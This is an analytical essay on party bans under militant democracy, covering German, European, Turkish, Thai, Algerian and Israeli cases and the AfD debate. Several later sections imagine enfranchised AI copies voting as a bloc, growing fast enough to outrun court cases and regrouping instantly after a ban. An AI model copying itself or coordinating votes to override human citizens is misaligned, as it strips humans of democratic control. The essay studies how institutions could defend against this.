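The Court has banned two parties, both in the 1950s. The Socialist Reich Party (SRP) modelled itself on the Nazi party and recruited many former Nazis as leaders. The Communist Party of Germany (KPD) wanted a dictatorship of the proletariat.

| Party | Application | Judgment | Electoral strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRP | November 1951 | October 1952 | 11 per cent in Lower Saxony, 1951 | Banned |
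| KPD | November 1951 | August 1956 | 2.2 per cent nationally, 1953 | Banned |
| NPD | December 2013 | January 2017 | 1.3 per cent nationally, 2013 | Not banned |
| Die Heimat, the renamed NPD | 2019 | January 2024 | 0.1 per cent nationally, 2021 | No state funding for six years |

When Germany's Constitutional Court banned the KPD in 1956, it held that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. The court expressly abandoned that view in 2017. It found that the NPD was working systematically towards an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, which violated both human dignity and democracy. But the party had about 5,000 members and no seats in any state parliament or the Bundestag, so the court unanimously rejected the application to ban it. The KPD would probably have survived under the new test, unless the judges had given weight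 to its backing from East Germany.

Parliament responded in 2017 by adding a lesser sanction to Article 21. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) describes its first use. All three bodies applied, and the judges excluded Die Heimat from public money for six years. The requirements are nearly the same as for a ban, except that the party need not have any prospect of success. Some Germans saw the ruling as a model for action against the much larger AfD, according to the BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat* (2024). Die Heimat had already lost its entitlement before the ruling because it won too few votes. Losing state funding would also matter less to a party whose voters were copies of an AI, since whoever paid for the copies could presumably pay for the campaign.

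The potentiality test suits human parties because they usually need years to become dangerous. If an AI party with the NPD's 1.3 per cent doubled its voters every year while other parties' votes stayed constant, it would have half of all votes in a little over six years. The judges could take this growth into account, because the factors they consider include whether membership is rising, but a case also takes time. Just over four years passed between the Bundesrat's decision to seek a ban on the NPD and the judgment. In a case of that length, a party that started with 5 per cent of the vote and grew at the same rate would have 47 per cent by the judgment.

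### The European Court and Refah

The European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of association, binds Germany and 45 other states. The leading judgment on party bans is the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Refah was an Islamist party that led Turkey's coalition government for about a year from June 1996. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 for activities against secularism, relying on what seven of the party's leading figures had said and done. The party's constitution and coalition programme contained nothing objectionable.

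The European judges held that a party may campaign to change a state's laws or constitution on two conditions. It must use legal and democratic means, and the change itself must be compatible with fundamental democratic principles. They then asked three questions about the ban:

1. Was there plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent?
2. Could the court attribute the leaders' and members' words and acts to the whole party?
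3. Did those words and acts give a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy?

The European Court of Human Rights relied on Refah's growth in judging whether the threat was imminent. The party won about 10 per cent in the local elections of 1989, 17 per cent in the general election of 1991 and 22 per cent in that of 1995, when it became the largest party in parliament. It took about 35 per cent in local elections a year later. A poll in January 1997 put it at 38 per cent and forecast that it might reach 67 per cent within four years. The judges acknowledged that such polls are uncertain but treated this one as evidence that Refah might soon govern alone. They added that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans.

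A forecast for a bloc of copies could be much more reliable than that poll, because it would depend more on hardware orders and copying rates than on people changing their minds. An AI party might therefore satisfy the first question while it still had few votes. A court would also have to decide whether it may ban a party because of votes that don't exist yet.

Seventeen judges agreed on the result in 2003, but a smaller panel had divided four to three in 2001. The three dissenters, in an opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, thought the dissolution disproportionate and pointed out that Refah was the fifteenth party Turkey's Constitutional Court had dissolved. Refah's lawyers objected that the party had never proposed a law based on sharia in a year of government. The majority replied that nobody could expect it to while a centre-right partner restrained it. That answer is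 reasonable but hard to disprove, since any party in a coalition can be accused of waiting.

The German judges maintain that their test is at least as strict as the European one. This is debatable, because requiring that a party's success be "at least possible" seems less strict than requiring a "sufficiently imminent" risk. The judges defend earlier bans by pointing to the Weimar Republic, and the European Court does allow for each country's history.

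Refah's leader, Necmettin Erbakan, had also proposed that citizens should choose their legal system according to their religion. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this because people would then have rights through their allegiance to a group rather than as individuals. A party that proposed one body of law for humans and another for digital minds would face the same objection if digital citizens had rights under the Convention. The Convention protects "everyone", and companies already rely on some of its articles, but no court has considered whether AI systems could.

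### Four imagined parties

Suppose that AI systems have become German citizens with equal votes, that each of these parties campaigns openly for its aim, and that the Court applies its current test.

| The party's aim | Does the aim attack the basic order? | Could the party succeed? | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| End human suffrage | Yes, both dignity and democracy | Yes, once the bloc is large or growing fast | Ban |
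| Shift public money to AI systems | No, if humans keep a dignified minimum | Yes | No ban |
| Let digital minds copy themselves without limit | Probably not | Yes | No ban |
| Take the vote from AI citizens | Yes, democracy | Yes, while humans are numerous | Ban |

The party to end human suffrage is the clearest case for a ban. The Federal Constitutional Court regards equal participation by all citizens as indispensable to democracy and rejects any concept that arbitrarily excludes people from it, even temporarily. Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution, but the court held in 2017 that it does not legitimise a party's fight against the basic order while the Basic Law is in force. The party's aim would be hard to prove, since a sensible party of this kind would not publish it. It might call only for a demanding voter exam, and the court would have to infer the aim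 from that.

The party that wants to divert resources is engaged in ordinary politics. Every government moves money from some citizens to others, and the judges want parties to be free to challenge even individual parts of the constitution. The answer would change if the party wanted to push humans below the minimum needed for a dignified life.

Unlimited copying is a harder case because it would exclude nobody, though it would reduce each human's share of the vote, perhaps almost to nothing. Opponents could repeat the objection about manufactured majorities, since the Court also protects the open formation of the people's will. But they would need to word it carefully, because the NPD warned of "foreign infiltration" of Germany, with or without naturalisation, and a complaint that too many digital minds were becoming citizens could sound much the same. A court might accept that copying is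 different because one owner can control it, but it has no precedent for banning a party that wants more citizens with equal rights.

The human party's aim comes closest to what the Court has condemned. In 2024 the judges objected that Die Heimat wanted to restrict democratic participation to ethnic Germans, regardless of citizenship. A party that wanted to restrict it to humans would also be excluding fellow citizens. It would probably say so openly, because the policy had been the law until recently. It would also have a good chance of success as long as humans cast a large share of the votes, whereas an AI party might still be small.

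Defenders of the human party could argue that removing AI voters would violate nobody's dignity, because the Federal Constitutional Court bases dignity exclusively on belonging to the human race. That may be right, although the judges were ruling out racism when they wrote it. Even so, an attack on democracy alone is enough for a ban. Defenders could also argue that the exclusion is not arbitrary, because no other voters can multiply at will. This argument is stronger, but it supports limiting the votes of copies more than it supports removing every AI citizen, including those that had never copied themselves. Human judges might also hesitate to ban a human party, and three of them would be enough to block a ban.

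Any party may therefore oppose giving AI systems the vote before they have it, as nearly all voters presumably would today, but the same policy could make a party unconstitutional once AI systems are citizens. A party that only wanted to stop further naturalisations would be safer. The NPD claimed to want no more than that, but the judges found that its programme left everyone outside its ethnic community practically without rights.

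### Could a constitution protect a "human state"?

Israeli law would be more favorable to the human party because it protects the state's identity as well as its form of government. Section 7A of *Basic Law: The Knesset* currently bars candidate lists that negate Israel's existence as a Jewish and democratic state, incite racism, or support armed struggle against Israel. Ben-Zaken, a Times of Israel blogger, traces this power to the Yeredor ruling of the 1960s, when the Supreme Court let officials disqualify a list although no statute allowed it. Later judges wanted the power to have a basis in a Basic Law, which parliament provided in 1985.

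The Central Elections Committee, which consists mostly of party representatives, makes the first decision, and the Supreme Court reviews it. In September 2022 the committee voted nine to five to disqualify Balad, an Arab party. Nine judges unanimously let it run, according to DT Next's *Israeli top court overturns election ban on Arab party*. The committee had also disqualified Balad in 2019, and the court reversed that decision too.

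Critics on the Israeli right think the judges have stopped enforcing the law. JNS's *The double standard of disqualification* argues that Balad plainly rejects the Jewish state because its platform demands a "state of all its citizens". An opinion article in Israel Hayom (2026) goes further and says that the Arab parties clearly violate section 7A because none of them embraces Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. But this reading would require Arab parties to affirm that idea, while the section bars parties for negating the state's Jewish character, which a party can decline to embrace without negating.

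Critics on the other side, such as the Arab rights organisation Adalah, which has defended Balad in court, object that the section makes Arab parties defend their right to exist at election after election. About a fifth of Israelis are Arabs, and the section lets the state exclude a party for wanting the state to belong to them equally. The Supreme Court has tried to reconcile "Jewish" with "democratic". In 2003 its president, Aharon Barak, held that the core of a Jewish state includes every Jew's right to immigrate, a Jewish majority, and the central place of Hebrew and Jewish heritage. He also held that a demand for civic equality did not in itself negate that core.

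A constitution that protected a "human and democratic state" in the same way might give humans a protection that Germany's eternity clause lacks. If judges read it as Barak read section 7A, a human majority would be part of the state's protected identity, and officials could exclude a party that advocated unlimited copying of AIs. AI citizens could reasonably answer that a state cannot give them equal votes and also forbid them to win. German judges might object to such a clause less than one would expect, since they rejected the NPD's ethnic state by appealing to a dignity that all humans share. But that reasoning condemns distinctions among humans and doesn't support ranking nonhuman citizens below them.

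The Israeli model would also be weak against a bloc that had already won an election. Parties sit on the committee roughly in proportion to their seats, so an AI majority would control it and could use it to disqualify human lists. The Knesset can also amend section 7A by an ordinary majority.

### Is it democratic to ban a party?

Philosophers have disputed this since before Loewenstein wrote. The case for militant democracy can be put as an argument with four premises:

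1. A majority can abolish democracy by lawful means.
2. Later majorities cannot reverse that decision by voting.
3. The right to take part in politics does not include a right to take it away from others.
4. Some institution can identify the parties that would do this before they are able to.
5. Therefore a democracy may restrict those parties.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, whom the Nazis removed from his chair in Cologne in 1933, accepted the first premise but rejected the conclusion. In *Defence of Democracy* (1932), he argued that a democracy that maintains itself against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy. He thought democrats who are losing should stay true to their principles and trust that people will want freedom again.

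Supporters of bans reply with the second premise. George van den Bergh, a Dutch lawyer, argued in a 1936 lecture that a democracy can tolerate almost any mistake except its own abolition, because voters can correct the others later. Bastiaan Rijpkema develops this argument in *Militant Democracy* (2018), which treats the capacity for self-correction as what makes democracy valuable. On his account, a ban protects future majorities from today's. Kelsen's defenders can answer that this lets a court overrule living voters in the name of people who have not yet voted, and that several dictatorships, such as Spain's, have ended without a war. But the Spaniards who lost their democracy in the 1930s waited about forty years for another free election.

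Most of the dispute over the third premise concerns how much follows from it. Alexander Kirshner argues in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) that even enemies of democracy have a genuine claim to take part, so a ban always wrongs them to some degree. He would allow the state to act only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, and he expects it to restore their rights as soon as it safely can. His position is much more restrained than that of Loewenstein, who regarded fascists as wartime enemies. It also better explains why the party to end human suffrage and the party to disenfranchise AI citizens should be treated the same.

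In *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman dispute the fourth premise. They argue that no democratic procedure can decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, because that decision determines who may take part in the procedure. In their view, the power to decide is therefore ultimately arbitrary, and its holders can use it against opponents who pose no threat. The legal record gives them some support. German judges applied the same sentence of the Basic Law in 1956 and 2017 but reached opposite views on whether a party with no chance of success can be banned, and in Israel rival politicians vote first on whether to bar a party from an election.

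Defenders can reply that courts always have to apply vague words, and that procedure can limit the damage. The German rules require an application from a body that answers to voters or their representatives, a public hearing, evidence free of state influence, and six votes out of eight. The first case against the NPD ended in 2003 because of state informants in the party and the six-vote rule. These safeguards seem a good answer when people agree on who the citizens are and disagree only about which parties threaten them.

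Kirshner's and Rijpkema's arguments protect the equal participation of citizens, and both assume agreement about who the citizens are. An AI electorate would remove that agreement. Humans who wanted to disenfranchise AI systems would deny attacking anyone's right to take part, since in their view AI systems should never have had one. If a court banned these humans' party, it would be using militant democracy to settle who belongs to the people, which Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman say no democratic procedure can decide. If the court refused to ban the party, it would be telling AI citizens that their vote was less secure than everyone else's.

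Loewenstein's description of the danger may suggest a less arbitrary rule. He wanted laws against the fascists' methods, such as uniforms and private armies, partly because officials could recognise these without judging anyone's ideas. The corresponding method for an AI bloc is the mass production of voters. A law against that would apply whether a firm copied friendly or hostile minds, and nobody would have to prove what the copies believed.

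## Have party bans stopped movements able to win majorities?

No democracy appears to have banned a movement that could win a majority, kept it out of power for good and remained a democracy. Most banned parties were small. In Turkey and Thailand, larger movements returned under new names, sometimes within months. In Algeria, the army kept one out of power by cancelling an election, and a civil war followed. Germans are now debating whether to seek a ban on the AfD, a far-right party that won more than two fifths of the vote in one state in September 2026.

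### Which parties democracies ban

Bourne and Casal Bértoa (2017), in *Germany no longer bans extremist parties*, found that 20 of the 37 European democracies they surveyed had banned at least one party between the Second World War and 2015. They counted 52 bans, 16 of them in Turkey. The Centre for European Reform's *Political bans may be legal, but they are unlikely to save democracy* counts only 32 over the same years, presumably under a narrower definition. Baraník (2025), in *Political party bans*, writes that every European Union member state allows bans at least in theory, though many have never used the power.

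Refah seems to be the only banned party in the survey that was close to winning a majority in free elections. It led Turkey's government and stood at 38 per cent in a poll a year before its closure. Half of the banned parties could win one or two per cent of the vote at most. But 14 were big enough to affect elections or coalitions, including Vlaams Blok, which had 24 per cent in Flanders, and the Basque party Batasuna, which usually won between 10 and 18 per cent in its region. Seven more had ruled dictatorships that had just fallen. The survey suggests a more mixed picture than the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Constitutional and Legal Provisions Relevant to the Prohibition* (2009), which stated that, outside Turkey, modern European bans had all concerned marginal and extremist parties.

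Many recent bans had a purpose other than stopping a party from taking power. In Verfassungsblog's *Party Bans and Populism in Europe*, Bourne describes a shift in the official reasons for bans, using the legal scholar Gur Bligh's distinction. Early post-war bans targeted parties that wanted to abolish democracy. Later ones mostly targeted parties with little chance of winning, to deny racists or supporters of terrorism the respectability of a place on the ballot.

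### Effects on votes and violence

There is little systematic evidence on whether party bans protect democracy. Schmotz and Gerschewski's *Is Militant Democracy Effective?* presents what they call the first large statistical test, using data on democracies from 1945 to 2024. They note that people often cite West Germany as the model of success, while Turkey's bans may have helped undermine its democracy.

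*The After Party*, a conference poster by Kao and Weigand, is the broadest study of how bans affect votes. It draws on 1,357 bans in 120 countries since 1900. Kao and Weigand compare the change in the vote of a banned party's wider political faction after the ban with trends elsewhere. They find no effect in mature democracies, but in autocracies bans diverted about half of the faction's votes. They think bans in democracies fail because most are incomplete, voters keep choosing similar parties, and other parties adopt some of the banned party's language to attract those voters. They also find that a faction is more likely to enter government after a ban than before it.

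The last finding needs care, because governments tend to ban growing parties, and some of these factions might have entered government even without a ban. A faction is also a broad category that can include both extremists and conservatives who accept elections. One of the poster's two case studies is Lower Saxony, where the neo-Nazi SRP had won 11 per cent before its ban in 1952. Three years later, the small conservative German Party got its only state premier there. If former SRP voters helped to put him in office, the right had gained a premier, but one who accepted elections, unlike the SRP.

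The other case study is Vlaams Blok, which dissolved itself in 2004 after Belgian courts found that it had broken the law against racism. Its members relaunched it as Vlaams Belang, which won nearly 23 per cent of the vote in Flanders in 2024, about the same share as before it dissolved.

Spain's Supreme Court banned the Basque party Batasuna in 2003 because of its ties to ETA, an armed separatist group. The party lost more support where the ban kept it out of local politics for longer, apparently because voters got to know other parties. Casal Bértoa and Bourne found in Turkey, Germany and Spain that banning a sizeable party also makes elections more volatile and changes which coalitions can form. These effects can occur even if the party's voters do not change their minds.

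There is even less evidence on whether bans reduce violence. Basedau et al. (2011) noted in *Parties in chains* that almost nobody had studied whether Africa's many bans on ethnic parties reduce conflict. ETA ended its armed campaign in 2011, eight years after the ban on Batasuna, but police had also arrested much of ETA's leadership. Bourne points out in *Party Bans as an Instrument of Militant Democracy* that Batasuna's successors returned legally after about a decade, and that Britain lifted its ban on Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, in the 1970s. Sinn Féin is now the largest party in Northern Ireland's assembly.

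### Turkey

Refah's members founded a replacement, the Virtue Party, in December 1997, a month before the Constitutional Court closed Refah. Virtue won 15 per cent of the vote in the 1999 election, and the Court closed it too in June 2001. Within two months, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, and his allies founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP). In November 2002 the AKP won 34 per cent of the vote but nearly two thirds of the seats, because few other parties passed the 10 per cent threshold.

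Erdoğan could not run for parliament in 2002 because he had been convicted for reciting a poem that a court considered an incitement to religious hatred. The new parliament amended the constitution so that he could run for a seat, and he became prime minister in March 2003. The two party closures and the ban on Erdoğan had kept the movement out of government for less than five and a half years.

The bans may have changed the movement's demands. Refah had campaigned as an Islamist party, whereas the AKP called itself conservative and democratic, and in its early years it pursued European Union membership. This gives some support to the view that bans discipline parties, though how much of the change was sincere is still disputed.

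In March 2008 the chief prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to close the AKP and bar 71 of its members from politics for five years. The party had won 47 per cent of the vote in a general election. On 30 July six of the eleven judges voted to close it, one short of the seven required. Ten agreed that it had become a centre of anti-secular activity, and the Court halved its state funding for a year. Duezgit (2008) attributes the decision to the risk of a political and economic crisis, public opposition to closure, the lack of a credible alternative government and the likely damage to relations with Europe.

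Andrew O'Donohue and Cem Tecimer argue in *Why Party Bans Often Don't Work* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the 2008 case to ban Turkey's AKP backfired. They say it convinced the party that it had to bring the judges under control and gave it an argument to put to voters. In 2010, 58 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that enlarged the Court and gave elected politicians more influence over its membership. The prosecutor had relied on weak evidence, such as an interview in which Erdoğan told a Malaysian newspaper that Turkey could show how Islam and democracy coexist. But the AKP might well have gone after the courts without the 2008 case, since it already had a parliamentary majority and many grievances.

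The Venice Commission observed in 2009 that no other European country would have allowed such a case against a governing party, because elsewhere politicians, not an ordinary prosecutor, decide whether to start one. That arrangement protects democracies from politically motivated prosecutors.

### Thailand

Thai judges have dissolved the country's most popular party several times, and each time its members have regrouped. Wikipedia's *List of banned political parties* records the dissolutions of 2007, 2008, 2020 and 2024 and the parties that followed. The legal grounds were mostly breaches of election or finance law, and the dissolutions usually benefited the army and its conservative allies. These cases are therefore a poor test of whether militant democracy is justified, but a better one of what dissolving a party achieves.

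Thai Rak Thai, the party of the businessman Thaksin Shinawatra, won three quarters of the seats in Thailand's 2005 election. Soldiers removed him in a coup the next year, and in May 2007 a tribunal dissolved the party and barred 111 of its executives from politics. Its members took over the People's Power Party, which came first in that December's election and formed a government. In December 2008 the Constitutional Court dissolved that party too. This time some of its members of parliament defected, and the opposition took office without an election. In 2010 protesters demanding a new vote occupied central Bangkok, and more than 90 people died in the clashes and the army's crackdown. Pheu Thai, the successor to both parties, won an outright majority in 2011 and governed until another coup in 2014.

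A younger, more liberal movement then went through the same cycle. Future Forward came third in 2019, and the Court dissolved it in February 2020 over a loan from its leader. Its successor, Move Forward, won the most seats in 2023, but senators appointed by the former military government stopped its leader from becoming prime minister. In August 2024 the Court dissolved Move Forward because it had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the monarchy. Its remaining members of parliament had a new party, the People's Party, within two days.

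In the general election of February 2026, the People's Party came second to the conservative Bhumjaithai, with fewer seats than Move Forward had won. Repeated dissolutions might have weakened the movement, because each one removed its best-known leaders. But Thailand had also been fighting Cambodia on their border, which favoured conservatives, so it is hard to judge how much the ban contributed.

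### Algeria

The Islamic Salvation Front (FIS) won 47 per cent of the vote in the first round of Algeria's first multi-party parliamentary election, on 26 December 1991. That gave it 188 of the 430 seats, 28 short of a majority. In January 1992 the army's generals forced the president to resign and cancelled the second round. A court dissolved the FIS in March.

The government interned thousands of FIS supporters in desert camps, and armed groups began to attack police, officials and then civilians. The war that followed killed an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people. The FIS never returned to legal politics, so the ban achieved its narrow aim.

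Defenders of the generals pointed out that one of the FIS's two main leaders had publicly rejected democracy as un-Islamic, and they argued that an FIS victory would have ended free elections in the country. Critics replied that the president would still have had the power to dissolve parliament, and that the army could have stepped in later if the FIS had cancelled an election. Nobody can settle this, because the army acted before the FIS had governed the country.

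Something similar happened in Estonia in 1934, but without a war. The Vaps Movement, a veterans' organisation with authoritarian leanings, had won a referendum on its draft constitution with 73 per cent of the vote and looked likely to win the presidency. The head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared an emergency, banned the movement and postponed the elections. He then ruled without opposition parties until the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

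| Movement | Support before the ban | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Refah and Virtue, Turkey, 1998 and 2001 | 35 per cent in local elections of 1996 | The AKP took office in 2002 |
| Thai Rak Thai, Thailand, 2007 | Three quarters of the seats in 2005 | Its successor governed within nine months |
| People's Power, Thailand, 2008 | Most seats in 2007 | Its successor governed in 2011 |
| Move Forward, Thailand, 2024 | Most seats in 2023 | Its successor came second in 2026 |
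| FIS, Algeria, 1992 | 47 per cent in the first round of 1991 | War, and no return |
| Vaps Movement, Estonia, 1934 | 73 per cent for its constitution in 1933 | Dictatorship, and no return |

### The dispute over the AfD

Germany has not yet tried to ban a party of this size. The AfD won 4.7 per cent in its first federal election, in 2013, and 20.8 per cent in February 2025, when it came second. In May 2025 the federal domestic intelligence agency reclassified the AfD from a suspected to a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation, saying that the whole party had an extremist character that disregarded human dignity. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) reports that on 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne largely granted the party's request for an interim order against the new classification. The main hearing is due to begin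 on 10 March 2027.

The AfD won 43.8 per cent of the vote in the Saxony-Anhalt state election on 6 September 2026, against 17.2 per cent for Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU), according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Deutschlandfunk's *Wird Ulrich Siegmund in Sachsen-Anhalt der erste AfD-Ministerpräsident?* gives the AfD 44.3 per cent. The party has 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament, which is due to elect a premier on 8 December. Its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, is three votes short of the majority he needs in the first two ballots, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Erster AfD-Regierungschef?* (2026). A third ballot requires only a majority of the votes cast, so he could win with 39 if enough of the other 44 members abstain or stay away.

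Supporters of a ban include most leading Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that Georg Maier, Thuringia's interior minister, concedes that success is not certain but considers applying for a ban a constitutional duty. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* describes a narrower proposal from Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister. They want a case against four eastern state branches of the AfD, including Saxony-Anhalt's, whose ethnic idea of the nation they consider an attack on human dignity.

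Most of the CDU and its Bavarian ally, the CSU, oppose an application, at least for now. Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister, wants to defeat the AfD by governing well. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warns a case could take years and still fail, as the one against the NPD did, and Markus Söder of Bavaria fears making the party a martyr. Merz says the legal hurdles are very high, although he has not ruled out action against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing. The law professor Frauke Rostalski objects that a ban would damage trust in the state and would not address the voters' concerns about migration, the economy and crime.

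The CDU is divided. Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked for a joint federal and state working group to examine all legal options, but a similar proposal did not reach the agenda when the interior ministers met in December. Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, expects an application in 2027.

In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults reported by Correctiv, 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent favoured one. Yang and Mares, in *How deep is public support for militant democracy?*, found in a national survey that warning centrist voters of a backlash substantially reduced their support for a ban, and that these voters preferred milder measures.

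The NPD clearly had unconstitutional aims but no prospect of achieving them. The AfD's prospect of success is not in dispute, and the argument is mostly about whether the whole party shares the aims of its more radical members. Waiting for the Cologne court would give the applicants better evidence on that question, but it would also give the AfD more time to win offices. Winning a state government would give it control of a police force and an intelligence service.

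Other politicians have begun to prepare for that without a ban. The interior ministers now need 13 of 16 votes for decisions that used to require unanimity, and the Bundestag has passed a bill that would let the other intelligence services restrict cooperation with a state if important security interests are at risk.

### Too small, then too large

A small party like the NPD is not dangerous enough to meet the legal test for a ban, while a large one like the AKP has voters, allies and offices that make a ban risky or impossible. Bourne explains that large populist parties are rarely banned because winning free elections gives them legitimacy and because they or their allies often sit in the bodies that would have to act. Rivals who at first refuse to work with these parties tend to drop that refusal as the parties' vote grows.

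Human parties usually take years to get from the first of those stages to the second. The AfD took more than eleven years to go from 4.7 to 20.8 per cent of the vote. A party that received every vote of an AI bloc doubling each year would do it in 29 months if the number of human votes stayed constant.

The table shows how long the interval would last if a court began to take the party seriously at 5 per cent, the share normally needed to win seats in the Bundestag. The interval's end points are rough, since no rule sets the size at which a party becomes too big to ban.

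| The interval closes when the party has | Reason | Bloc doubles every year | Bloc doubles every nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Roughly the AfD's share in 2025, with no application | 27 months | 20 months |
| One third | It can block two-thirds votes, including those that elect constitutional judges | 39 months | 29 months |
| Half | It controls the Bundestag and can choose the government | 51 months | 38 months |

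The NPD case took 49 months from the Bundesrat's decision to the judgment. A case that long would fit only the longest of these intervals, and only if the Bundesrat decided within two months of the party reaching 5 per cent. Courts can work much faster, as the German judges did over the SRP (11 months) and the Turkish judges over the AKP (four and a half months). But politicians also need time to decide. Germans have been debating an AfD ban with growing intensity since 2023, and in three years a party whose bloc doubled every year would grow from 5 to 30 per cent.

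Judges could lengthen the interval by acting on forecasts, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it relied partly on a poll about Refah. If they were willing to ban a party with 1 per cent of the vote because its owner had ordered enough hardware to give it a majority, they would have 29 more months to act. But the ban would rest on a prediction that the owner could falsify by cancelling the order. There would be no interval if a legislature enfranchised enough digital minds on one day.

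Human politicians might hesitate less to ban an AI party than they have to ban the AfD, whose supporters are their neighbours and former voters. Bourne finds that democracies are more likely to ban a party when public debate presents it as a threat to the community's existence. For human parties that usually requires a link to violence, but an AI party that was about to outnumber everyone else might not need one. However, Duezgit thinks fear of a crisis helped save the AKP from a ban, and the same fear would discourage banning an AI party if AI systems ran the payment system and the hospitals by then.

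### Voters who can regroup at once

After a ban, the party's supporters can vote for someone else at the next election. Human movements that start again lose their name, money, offices and best-known leaders, and some supporters drift away, as Batasuna's did. Copies of one digital mind would lose very little. Any of them could replace a banned leader, and they could all settle on the same new party without a meeting, because each would expect the others to reason as it did.

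German law prohibits organisations that replace a banned party, but the copies could all vote for an existing human party with lawful aims. That party would then have a strong reason to move towards them, as Kao and Weigand found that other parties do after a ban. To prevent this, the state would have to keep every list that the bloc might support off the ballot. Spanish judges did something similar when they excluded lists they regarded as continuations of Batasuna, and the party asked its supporters to spoil their ballots. If half of the electorate did the same, a parliament elected by the other half would find it hard to claim that it represented the people.

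Bans have been more successful at changing what movements ask for. The AKP dropped Refah's Islamist label, and Batasuna's successors had to reject ETA's violence in their statutes before the courts would let them stand. If parties that wanted to end human suffrage were banned, an AI owner might choose to copy minds that accepted human suffrage. This would benefit humans if the acceptance was genuine and lasted, but courts would find that hard to check. Turkish secularists who distrusted the AKP's new programme had the same difficulty.

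O'Donohue and Tecimer recommend narrower measures, such as freezing a party's assets or prosecuting individual leaders. An AI party's most important assets would be the computers its voters run on, which a company might own instead of the party. Seizing them would stop the company from making more voters, but the existing copies would still be citizens. Switching them off before an election would take away their vote, which a party ban is supposed to leave intact.

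## Could other protections for humans be both durable and fair?

A protection for humans can outlast the growth of an AI bloc if it works the same way however many voters the bloc has. A human veto over certain laws, a fixed share of seats and a rule that copies share one vote all meet that condition. The rule on copies is the easiest to defend as fair, since it limits what anyone can gain by copying, and a veto reserved for humans is the hardest. Any of these protections can fail if an ordinary majority can redefine its terms.

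### The objection from equality

A defender of AI citizens could object to entrenched protections for humans as follows:

1. In a democracy, all citizens have equal votes.
2. AI citizens are the equals of human citizens.
3. Once humans are a small minority, entrenchment lets them veto what most citizens want.
4. People whose group holds such a veto have more than an equal vote.
5. Therefore entrenched protections for a human minority are unjust.

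Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad give a reason to take the claim of equality seriously. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), they imagine Emma, an AI whose mind works much like an ordinary adult's. Laws and company rules shape her life, but she has no say in them, and her maker forbids her to express political views because they might anger its users. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement.

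MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see a case for giving digital people negative rights (rights against interference), such as the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans. These would protect Emma from much abuse, but she would still live under laws made by others, and a vote that could never change anything would not improve her position much.

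### Do supermajority rules make votes unequal?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting respects people who disagree, because it gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects on similar grounds to supermajority rules, which give extra weight to votes for the status quo. Under a two-thirds rule, each vote against an amendment cancels two votes for it.

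A two-thirds rule doubles the weight of every vote against an amendment, whether a human or an AI citizen casts it. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule favours one option but still treats all voters alike. So a supermajority rule does not, strictly speaking, give humans more than an equal vote, whereas a veto reserved for humans does.

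Schwartzberg's point still applies in practice because the status quo is not neutral. If humans start with nearly all the property and offices, doubling the weight of votes against change mostly helps humans. She prefers simple majorities with slow, careful deliberation, but a bloc that doubles in size every year could easily win a second vote after a pause.

In a 2006 article against judicial review, Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote concerns. His case for majorities depends on the assumption that most citizens care about everyone's rights, even when they disagree about what those rights are. This assumption would fail if someone selected and copied minds that were indifferent to humans. If digital minds did care about human rights, Waldron's argument would count against a human veto, though humans would also have less need of one.

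The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in 2004 that simple majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do, because today's losers can offer some of today's winners a better deal and form a new majority. This is a good reason for human minorities to prefer majority rule, but the protection depends on the winners wanting different things, so it would not help humans against AI copies that all have the same non-indexical goals.

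### How many citizens is a copied mind?

AI citizens could be the equals of human ones without each running copy having a vote. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's account of a person as someone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without being conscious, though they think no current system does. They would count such a system as a person in the full sense, and they reject adding a test for consciousness to exclude it.

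Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject applying existing rules unchanged to a being that can split and merge at will. They point out that "one person, one vote" assumes persons who are separate and easy to count, and they leave open how many votes such a being should have.

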